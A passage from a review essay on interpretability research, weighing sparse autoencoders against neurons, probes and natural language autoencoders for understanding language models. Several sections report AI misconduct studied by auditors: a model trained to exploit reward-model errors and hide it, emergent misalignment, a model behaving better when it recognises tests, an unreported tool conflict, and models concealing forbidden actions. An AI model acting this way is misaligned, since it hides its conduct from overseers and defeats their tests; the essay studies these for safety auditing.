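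They tested this on two embedding models with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70 per cent of the directions in the SAE with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger one. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their directions, compared with a median of 1 per cent for principal components. The general "a" latent got worse as the dictionary grew, then recovered in the largest SAEs. The decline disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many latents at once as the largest. Splitting may therefore result mostly from forcing SAEs to use too few latents at once.

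This partly fits the results of Korznikov and colleagues. Their SAEs recovered the common features when features differed in frequency, as the theory predicts. But three designs failed almost completely when all features were equally common, which is harder to reconcile with the theory. This may be because the theorem covers dictionaries close to the best possible, and training may not find one.

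The evidence for atoms is also limited to embedding models, and nobody has shown that the same pattern holds for the activations of a model that writes text token by token. Peng and colleagues counted two directions as a match if they were within about 45 degrees of each other, which is far closer than chance in thousands of dimensions but still allows real differences between them. They compared dictionaries with one another but did not test what the models do with the directions, so a stable latent could reflect a regularity in the activations that the model never uses.

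### The return to neurons

Neurons, by contrast, are certainly parts of the model, but it is less clear whether anyone can understand them. Most researchers turned to SAEs because they thought no one could.

Some of that pessimism came from an unfair comparison. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that lets Llama 3.1 8B make verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The athlete that the managers like does". Earlier studies had represented "neurons" by the coordinates of the MLP's output, after the layer has mixed its neurons together. Using the neurons themselves made the sets about 100 times smaller. With a newer method for estimating each unit's influence, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, and neurons were as sparse a basis as SAE latents. Arora and colleagues also studied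 how the model names the capital of the state containing a given city, which researchers had previously traced with a cross-layer transcoder, and found neurons for the intermediate step of identifying the state. But these neurons may have different functions in other contexts.

Cammarata, now at the AI company Goodfire, made a much broader argument in October 2026. He now thinks he and Olah misread the InceptionV1 circuit that seemed to store a car signal in dog neurons, because no later neuron reads the signal back out of that combination. He also points out that it was the only such circuit they found. When he retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements in architecture, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

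He also trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks saved space through superposition, smaller ones should have more neurons that each have several unrelated meanings. Instead, their neurons represented broader categories, such as all cars rather than particular kinds. This is good evidence against superposition in InceptionV1, but it classifies images, and a language model has far more to represent.

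For language models, Cammarata's evidence is more preliminary. A neuron in a modern model can output positive or negative numbers, and he treats each sign, or "pole", separately. He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He attributes most apparent polysemanticity to neurons extending what they already detect. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

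He acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations to include. Bricken and colleagues included weak activations and used a far smaller model when they found a median score of 0 for neurons, so the two results conflict less than they appear to.

According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, Cammarata thinks the famous neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that they share. Of the two sceptics in the report, Chris Potts of Stanford University thought Cammarata's essay was little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' workings.

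### Tests of the neuron view

A companion paper the following month, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reported three tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks, or "experts".

They first switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in the selected experts. The model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9 per cent, so its predictions seem to depend mostly on a small share of strong activations. They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the results into distinct roles. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the others. Finally, AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons, and a language model using these descriptions was 95 per cent accurate at distinguishing passages that activate a neuron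 from random text.

Random text is an easy comparison, and Korznikov and colleagues showed that a good description proves little about SAE latents. A stricter test replaced a neuron's real activity with activity predicted from its description. In the range where the neuron is strongly active, this repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from switching it off. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons really are polysemantic. They also define a neuron's role by its connections, so two inputs that seem unrelated can count as one role if the network processes them in the same way.

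*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what neurons contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B pushes the model towards the word "John" both when it fires for the Gospel of John and when it fires for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. The neuron would look clearly polysemantic if judged only by what makes it fire.

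In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. Neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to other layers across most of the model. Making the model get a fact wrong usually meant changing many neurons, but most of these represented concepts related to the fact. The 1 per cent figure doesn't rule out a neuron that contributes one concept in some texts and an unrelated one in others. Someone reading a single answer could usually tell which concept applied, but a description of the neuron for every context would have to cover both.

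The most direct reply to Goodfire so far is *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026). For 23 open models, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons each must keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. Larger models needed more neurons per token, but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. The largest model therefore needed an average of about 4,600 neurons in each of its 62 layers for a single token.

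The study also found that Goodfire left out an expert that processes every token when it calculated the share kept as 7.8 per cent. Including that expert raises the share to about 18 per cent under the same rule. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the model had already sorted the tokens between experts, though this may not apply to the model Goodfire used.

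None of this contradicts the claim that most neurons have one main job, which inneratom-ai has not yet tested. A large model could use 286,000 neurons on a token, each with a clear meaning, but a complete explanation of even that one token would be very long. SAEs could give a shorter explanation, with fewer than 300 latents active per token at one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, although they leave out part of the activation to do so.

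### Where superposition might remain

The residual stream may be in superposition even if neurons are not. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks that models that need most of their capacity compress features in the residual stream but not in their neurons. The residual stream needs compression more because it carries the results of every earlier layer and is usually several times narrower than a layer of neurons. If neurons were in superposition too, she argues, interference would create too much noise, and correcting it would probably take more capacity than superposition saved. She also cites a method for breaking a model's weights into separate components, which found fewer active components in the MLPs than there were neurons.

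Others still think superposition affects both. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), which Anthropic published three months before Shone and Dunlap's study, treats neurons as polysemantic. It also describes a problem that a perfect dictionary would not solve. Features communicate through the narrow residual stream, so the weights can show strong connections between features that never occur together. Researchers would have to separate these accidental connections from the useful ones.

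If superposition occurs in both the residual stream and the MLPs, there is a case for training SAEs on the residual stream and SAEs or transcoders on the MLPs. Peng and colleagues' theory also implies that the dictionaries should be very large and allow enough latents to be active at once. If Linsefors is right, only the residual stream needs a dictionary. There would still be a reason to train the SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, but not Bricken and colleagues' original SAE, which they trained on neurons. The case would also be weaker for the transcoders behind Anthropic's attribution graphs, which are mainly meant to replace neurons that nobody could interpret.

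Cammarata's position gives SAEs the smallest role. If neurons are interpretable and their outputs mean roughly the same thing from layer to layer, researchers could describe much of the residual stream as a sum of known contributions without training a dictionary. They would still have to account for what the attention layers add, which the studies of MLP neurons don't cover.

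## Do sparse autoencoders help with practical tasks, and why did the laboratories change course?

An SAE could be useful even if its latents are not the units in which the model computes. Someone who wants to detect dangerous requests, or learn why a model gave a strange answer, may not need a complete account of the model. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, whose team had spent much of the previous year on SAEs, tried using them to detect when a user wants a chatbot's help with something harmful.

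The researchers compared two kinds of probe. An ordinary linear probe uses every number in an activation, while an SAE probe uses only one latent or a handful. Both learn from labelled examples, which usually contain accidental clues. The researchers expected an SAE probe to pick up fewer of these clues because it could draw on only a few concepts, and therefore to do better on kinds of prompt that were absent from training.

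The training set combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, with harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, the researchers added jailbreaks, texts meant to trick a model into complying. They also turned some harmful-looking prompts into innocent ones, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The final test used different datasets, jailbreaks and innocent requests, such as repeating the text in capital letters. The training set had 4,046 prompts and the final test had 3,850. The probes read layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

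The linear probe ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one with probability 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single latent could not fit the training data. With about 20 latents, an SAE probe did nearly as well as the linear probe on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

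Another experiment by Smith and colleagues helps explain this result. They trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation, which includes the contribution of every active latent. This probe scored 0.002 lower on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones than a probe trained on the original activations. The reconstruction therefore left out information that mattered most on unfamiliar prompts.

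The SAE did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless prompts, which came from Alpaca, included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The researchers removed clues like this before comparing the probes. This presumably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison understates what the SAE contributed. However, researchers can also find such clues without an SAE, for example by reading the passages that most strongly activate a linear probe.

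### Probing, steering and unlearning

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) compared SAE probes with standard probes on a wide range of datasets. SAE probes outperformed standard ones only rarely, when many of the labels were wrong or possibly when there was little data. They did better on simple datasets where one latent closely matched the concept. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, also found that linear probes were better than SAE probes at detecting deception.

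Some results favour SAEs. In a separate study of requests for help with misusing biology, Bricken and colleagues found a slight advantage for SAEs when they took each latent's highest value across the whole prompt. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that this technique did not consistently beat probes that learn which tokens to attend to. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, cites a study by Nguyen and colleagues in which SAEs seemed better at recognising personal information, though not when all the data was in English.

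The main negative result for steering comes from *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu and colleagues in which a model must follow an instruction while also bringing in a chosen concept. Steering with SAE latents did worse than several simple methods, including asking for the concept in the prompt.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly rebut this. When they used supervision to select and label the latents, the SAEs came close to the performance of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains relatively few parameters, on the same benchmark. This suggests that the SAEs already contained good steering directions and that much of the difficulty lay in finding them. But one attraction of an SAE is that it finds concepts without supervision. Anyone who has labelled examples of a concept can train a probe or calculate a steering vector without first training an SAE.

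Farrell and colleagues studied unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model while leaving the rest intact. Suppressing several biology-related latents at once removed some knowledge, but the side effects were at least as large as those of an existing method.

With all this in mind, Smith and colleagues announced that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", meaning work aimed at understanding and improving SAEs. They kept SAEs as a tool and did not advise everyone else to stop, but they suspected that the field had invested too much in them. They wanted future work to study why SAEs fail on practical tasks instead of seeking slightly better reconstructions with slightly fewer latents. They said they might return to this research if someone made progress on the main problems. Their next projects were comparing models before and after training,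 studying models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length before answering.

### Marks's objection

Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, thought the probing test showed little about SAEs in particular. Even if an SAE split every activation perfectly into concepts that people understand, harmful intent might depend on a hundred of those concepts, each contributing a little. A probe with 20 latents would miss most of them, while a linear probe could use them all. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, and he saw no strong reason to expect that they would. By the time they published, Smith and colleagues were also no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should have outperformed the linear probe.

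The objection works well against the sparse probes, but it doesn't explain why the probe on reconstructed activations scored lower. That probe could use all the active latents, and its score would not have changed if the SAE had reconstructed the activations perfectly. The lower score reflects information lost by the SAE, which is a fault of the SAE, although this is only part of the case against using SAEs as detectors.

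Marks also placed some of the blame on interpretability as a whole. He does not count a probe used only as a classifier as an interpretability method, because nobody has to understand the direction it finds. If such a probe performs best, the task may not need interpretability.

Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that this test was only one of his reasons for changing his mind. He said that several practical applications had failed, that SAEs had faults such as absorption and missing features, and that most of the successes were contrived or had to do with discovery. He argued that finding uses for SAEs should not be so hard if they were as good as people had hoped. He would have been content with an SAE probe that came close to the linear one, but he took a large gap to mean that the SAE had not found the right concepts, either because the model has no single concept of harmful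 intent or because the SAE had missed it.

They came closer to agreeing on what SAEs are good for. Nanda thought most of the interesting applications were in discovery and generating hypotheses. Marks agreed with another participant who compared SAEs to clustering, which sorts unlabeled data into groups. He wrote that he had always treated SAEs that way, but that researchers who had hoped for a complete and accurate inventory of a model's concepts had good reason to be disappointed.

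Even so, Marks attributed only about 35 per cent of interpretability's expected value to finding unforeseen problems. He cared more about known problems for which nobody can collect the right data. In an earlier study, he and his colleagues had a classifier that predicted people's professions from their biographies but relied partly on gender. They identified gender-related latents from their descriptions and switched them off, without any examples that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words from the text was later found to work well too. Marks conceded that this showed the task was easier than he had thought, but maintained that few other methods could work under the same restrictions in a harder case. Another participant doubted that such cases would come up often if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

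### Finding hidden causes

The auditing game, which Marks and other researchers published in 2025, is the best-known test of SAEs as a tool for discovery. They trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They first trained it on documents about a fictitious Oxford study that listed 52 such errors, including a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so.

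Four teams who did not know the objective then tried to find it. Three succeeded, using SAEs, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth failed. It could talk to the model but had no access to its internals or training data. An SAE can help here because an investigator can see which latents are active during a suspicious answer and then read the training documents that activate those latents most strongly.

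But semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query, also did well in the game. Google DeepMind later commented that some solutions amounted to "a fancy semantic search", because the data the teams received included a small share of obviously suspicious documents. A model that picked up a bad goal by accident might have no such documents in its training data. The game is good evidence that SAEs can lead an investigator to a hidden goal, but weak evidence that they are necessary.

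OpenAI researchers used an SAE to study a problem without a planted answer. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) concerns models that are trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or incorrect health advice, and then behave badly on unrelated topics. The researchers compared latents in GPT-4o before and after such training to find those that had become more active. One normally fired on quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning it up made the original model misbehave, and turning it down made the retrained models behave better. The latent also helped distinguish misaligned models from well-behaved ones.

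The latent led to the hypothesis that the bad examples strengthen a kind of character the model had already learned from ordinary text. A simpler method, such as subtracting the average activation before training from the average afterwards, could also have produced a direction for steering, but without a set of passages linking that direction to villains.

In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda gave a general rule. He said SAEs are "actually pretty great" when researchers don't know what is causing a behaviour and need ideas, but linear probes and steering vectors do better when they already know which concept they want to detect or change. Most of the evidence fits this rule, including the question-mark latent in DeepMind's own data. But the value of SAEs for generating hypotheses is hard to measure, because a hypothesis is only useful once another method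 has confirmed it, and a tool that needs less compute might have suggested the same one.

### DeepMind's pragmatic programme

By then, Nanda's team had also given up complete reverse engineering of neural networks as its main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, choosing a task on current models that would show progress on that problem, and trying the simplest methods first.

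Google DeepMind's main example was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, but it had also become much better at recognising that they were tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between its activations on two prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user, and subtracted this direction while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. Google DeepMind thought it unlikely that the direction itself contained something that caused misbehaviour. SAEs did not beat this simple method, though the DeepMind team would have predicted a year earlier that they would make such steering easier.

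DeepMind changed course partly because of problems with SAEs. In the first half of 2024, the team found designs with lower reconstruction error, but it could not say what an SAE with a given error was good for. The error also showed no sign of disappearing. Larger SAEs kept capturing new concepts from the error of smaller ones, so the error was not just interference between known features. The team thought the same lessons probably applied to transcoders and crosscoders.

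The team also had reasons to change course that did not depend on how well SAEs worked. Models had begun to show behaviour that researchers could previously only speculate about, such as scheming and recognising when they were being tested. Models also worked through long chains of reasoning and used external tools, whereas most interpretability methods examine the calculation behind a single token. The team considered it plausible that artificial general intelligence was only two to five years away, so it preferred research that would produce useful results soon.

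The new programme still included SAEs. Google DeepMind's companion post on research areas lists them among the tools for suggesting why a model did something and for exploring large datasets. In one example, researchers ran responses from several chatbots through open models with SAEs and found that Grok-4 was unusually cautious. Later that month, DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a large collection of SAEs and transcoders for its Gemma 3 models.

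### Describing activations in words

Anthropic developed a competitor for the task at which SAEs were supposed to be best. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the list of latents with ordinary text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models that start as copies of the one under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation *h* and writes a few paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises

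L = ‖h − reconstructor(verbaliser(h))‖²

As with an SAE, the aim is to rebuild the activation, and nobody has to supply correct explanations. Without preparation, the verbaliser produces nonsense, so the researchers first trained both models on summaries Claude had written of the text leading up to each activation. The reconstructions explained about 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in the activations after this stage, and 60 to 80 per cent after full training.

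An SAE has a fixed set of latents, and someone has to work out what each one means. An NLA's output is readable at once and can describe concepts that have no latent. But an advantage of SAEs is that each latent has a definite strength and direction, so researchers can switch it off or trace its effect on later layers. An NLA's text has no strength or direction, so to steer with it, researchers have to edit the text, run both versions through the reconstructor and use the difference between the results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this method to try to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", and it worked about half the time.

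NLAs also produce false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, one NLA's output included a specific source that the passage did not mention. The general themes are more reliable than the details, and claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. The researchers could check this only for claims about the input text, since nobody can check claims about the model's beliefs in the same way.

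Anthropic used NLAs in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before their release. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLAs' explanations repeatedly described the user as a native Russian speaker, well before the model began its answer. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

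This work still used SAE latents, mainly for checking. In another case from the Opus 4.6 audit, a calculation tool had been rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance. An attribution graph built from SAE latents supported this. A latent for numbers ending in 91 was active before the model called the tool, and it outweighed a latent for the tool's result.

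The most direct comparison between NLAs and SAEs is a new version of the auditing game. Bricken and colleagues had shown that AI agents could find the hidden objective with an SAE trained on the invented documents, but not with one trained on text without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained both an SAE and an NLA on general text. Agents with the NLA could find the objective without seeing any of the model's training data. SAEs did not reliably help in any of the set-ups. They revealed latents for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

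This is a serious result against SAEs in the role their critics still thought they could fill, but several choices favoured the NLA. The NLA started as a copy of the altered model, so it already had some knowledge of the invented study. The researchers placed both tools at a layer where earlier work had found the relevant concept, and the output of NLAs at a later layer did not mention reward models. They also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, because they thought the old rules undervalued it. When agents could search the invented documents directly, they did well with search alone, and adding the NLA did not improve their results.

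### Anthropic's change of priorities

Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that Anthropic's team had also moved away from its original programme. The team's main aim had been to understand models fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It had built the SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and the later attribution graphs for this purpose. Over the previous year, it had turned to work that might improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studying models' cognition at other levels of abstraction.

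Much of Lindsey's explanation is that Anthropic urgently needs a way to tell what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved. Developers can often catch misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, but newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needs to be able to investigate such incidents.

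These reasons would apply even if SAEs had no faults. They explain why a team would postpone a complete account of a model, but not which tools it should use in the meantime. The case for using something other than an SAE rests on the practical comparisons, which Anthropic has not treated as final. In June 2026, a month after the NLA paper, it published work from its fellowship programme on a new variant, the turn-averaged sparse autoencoder.
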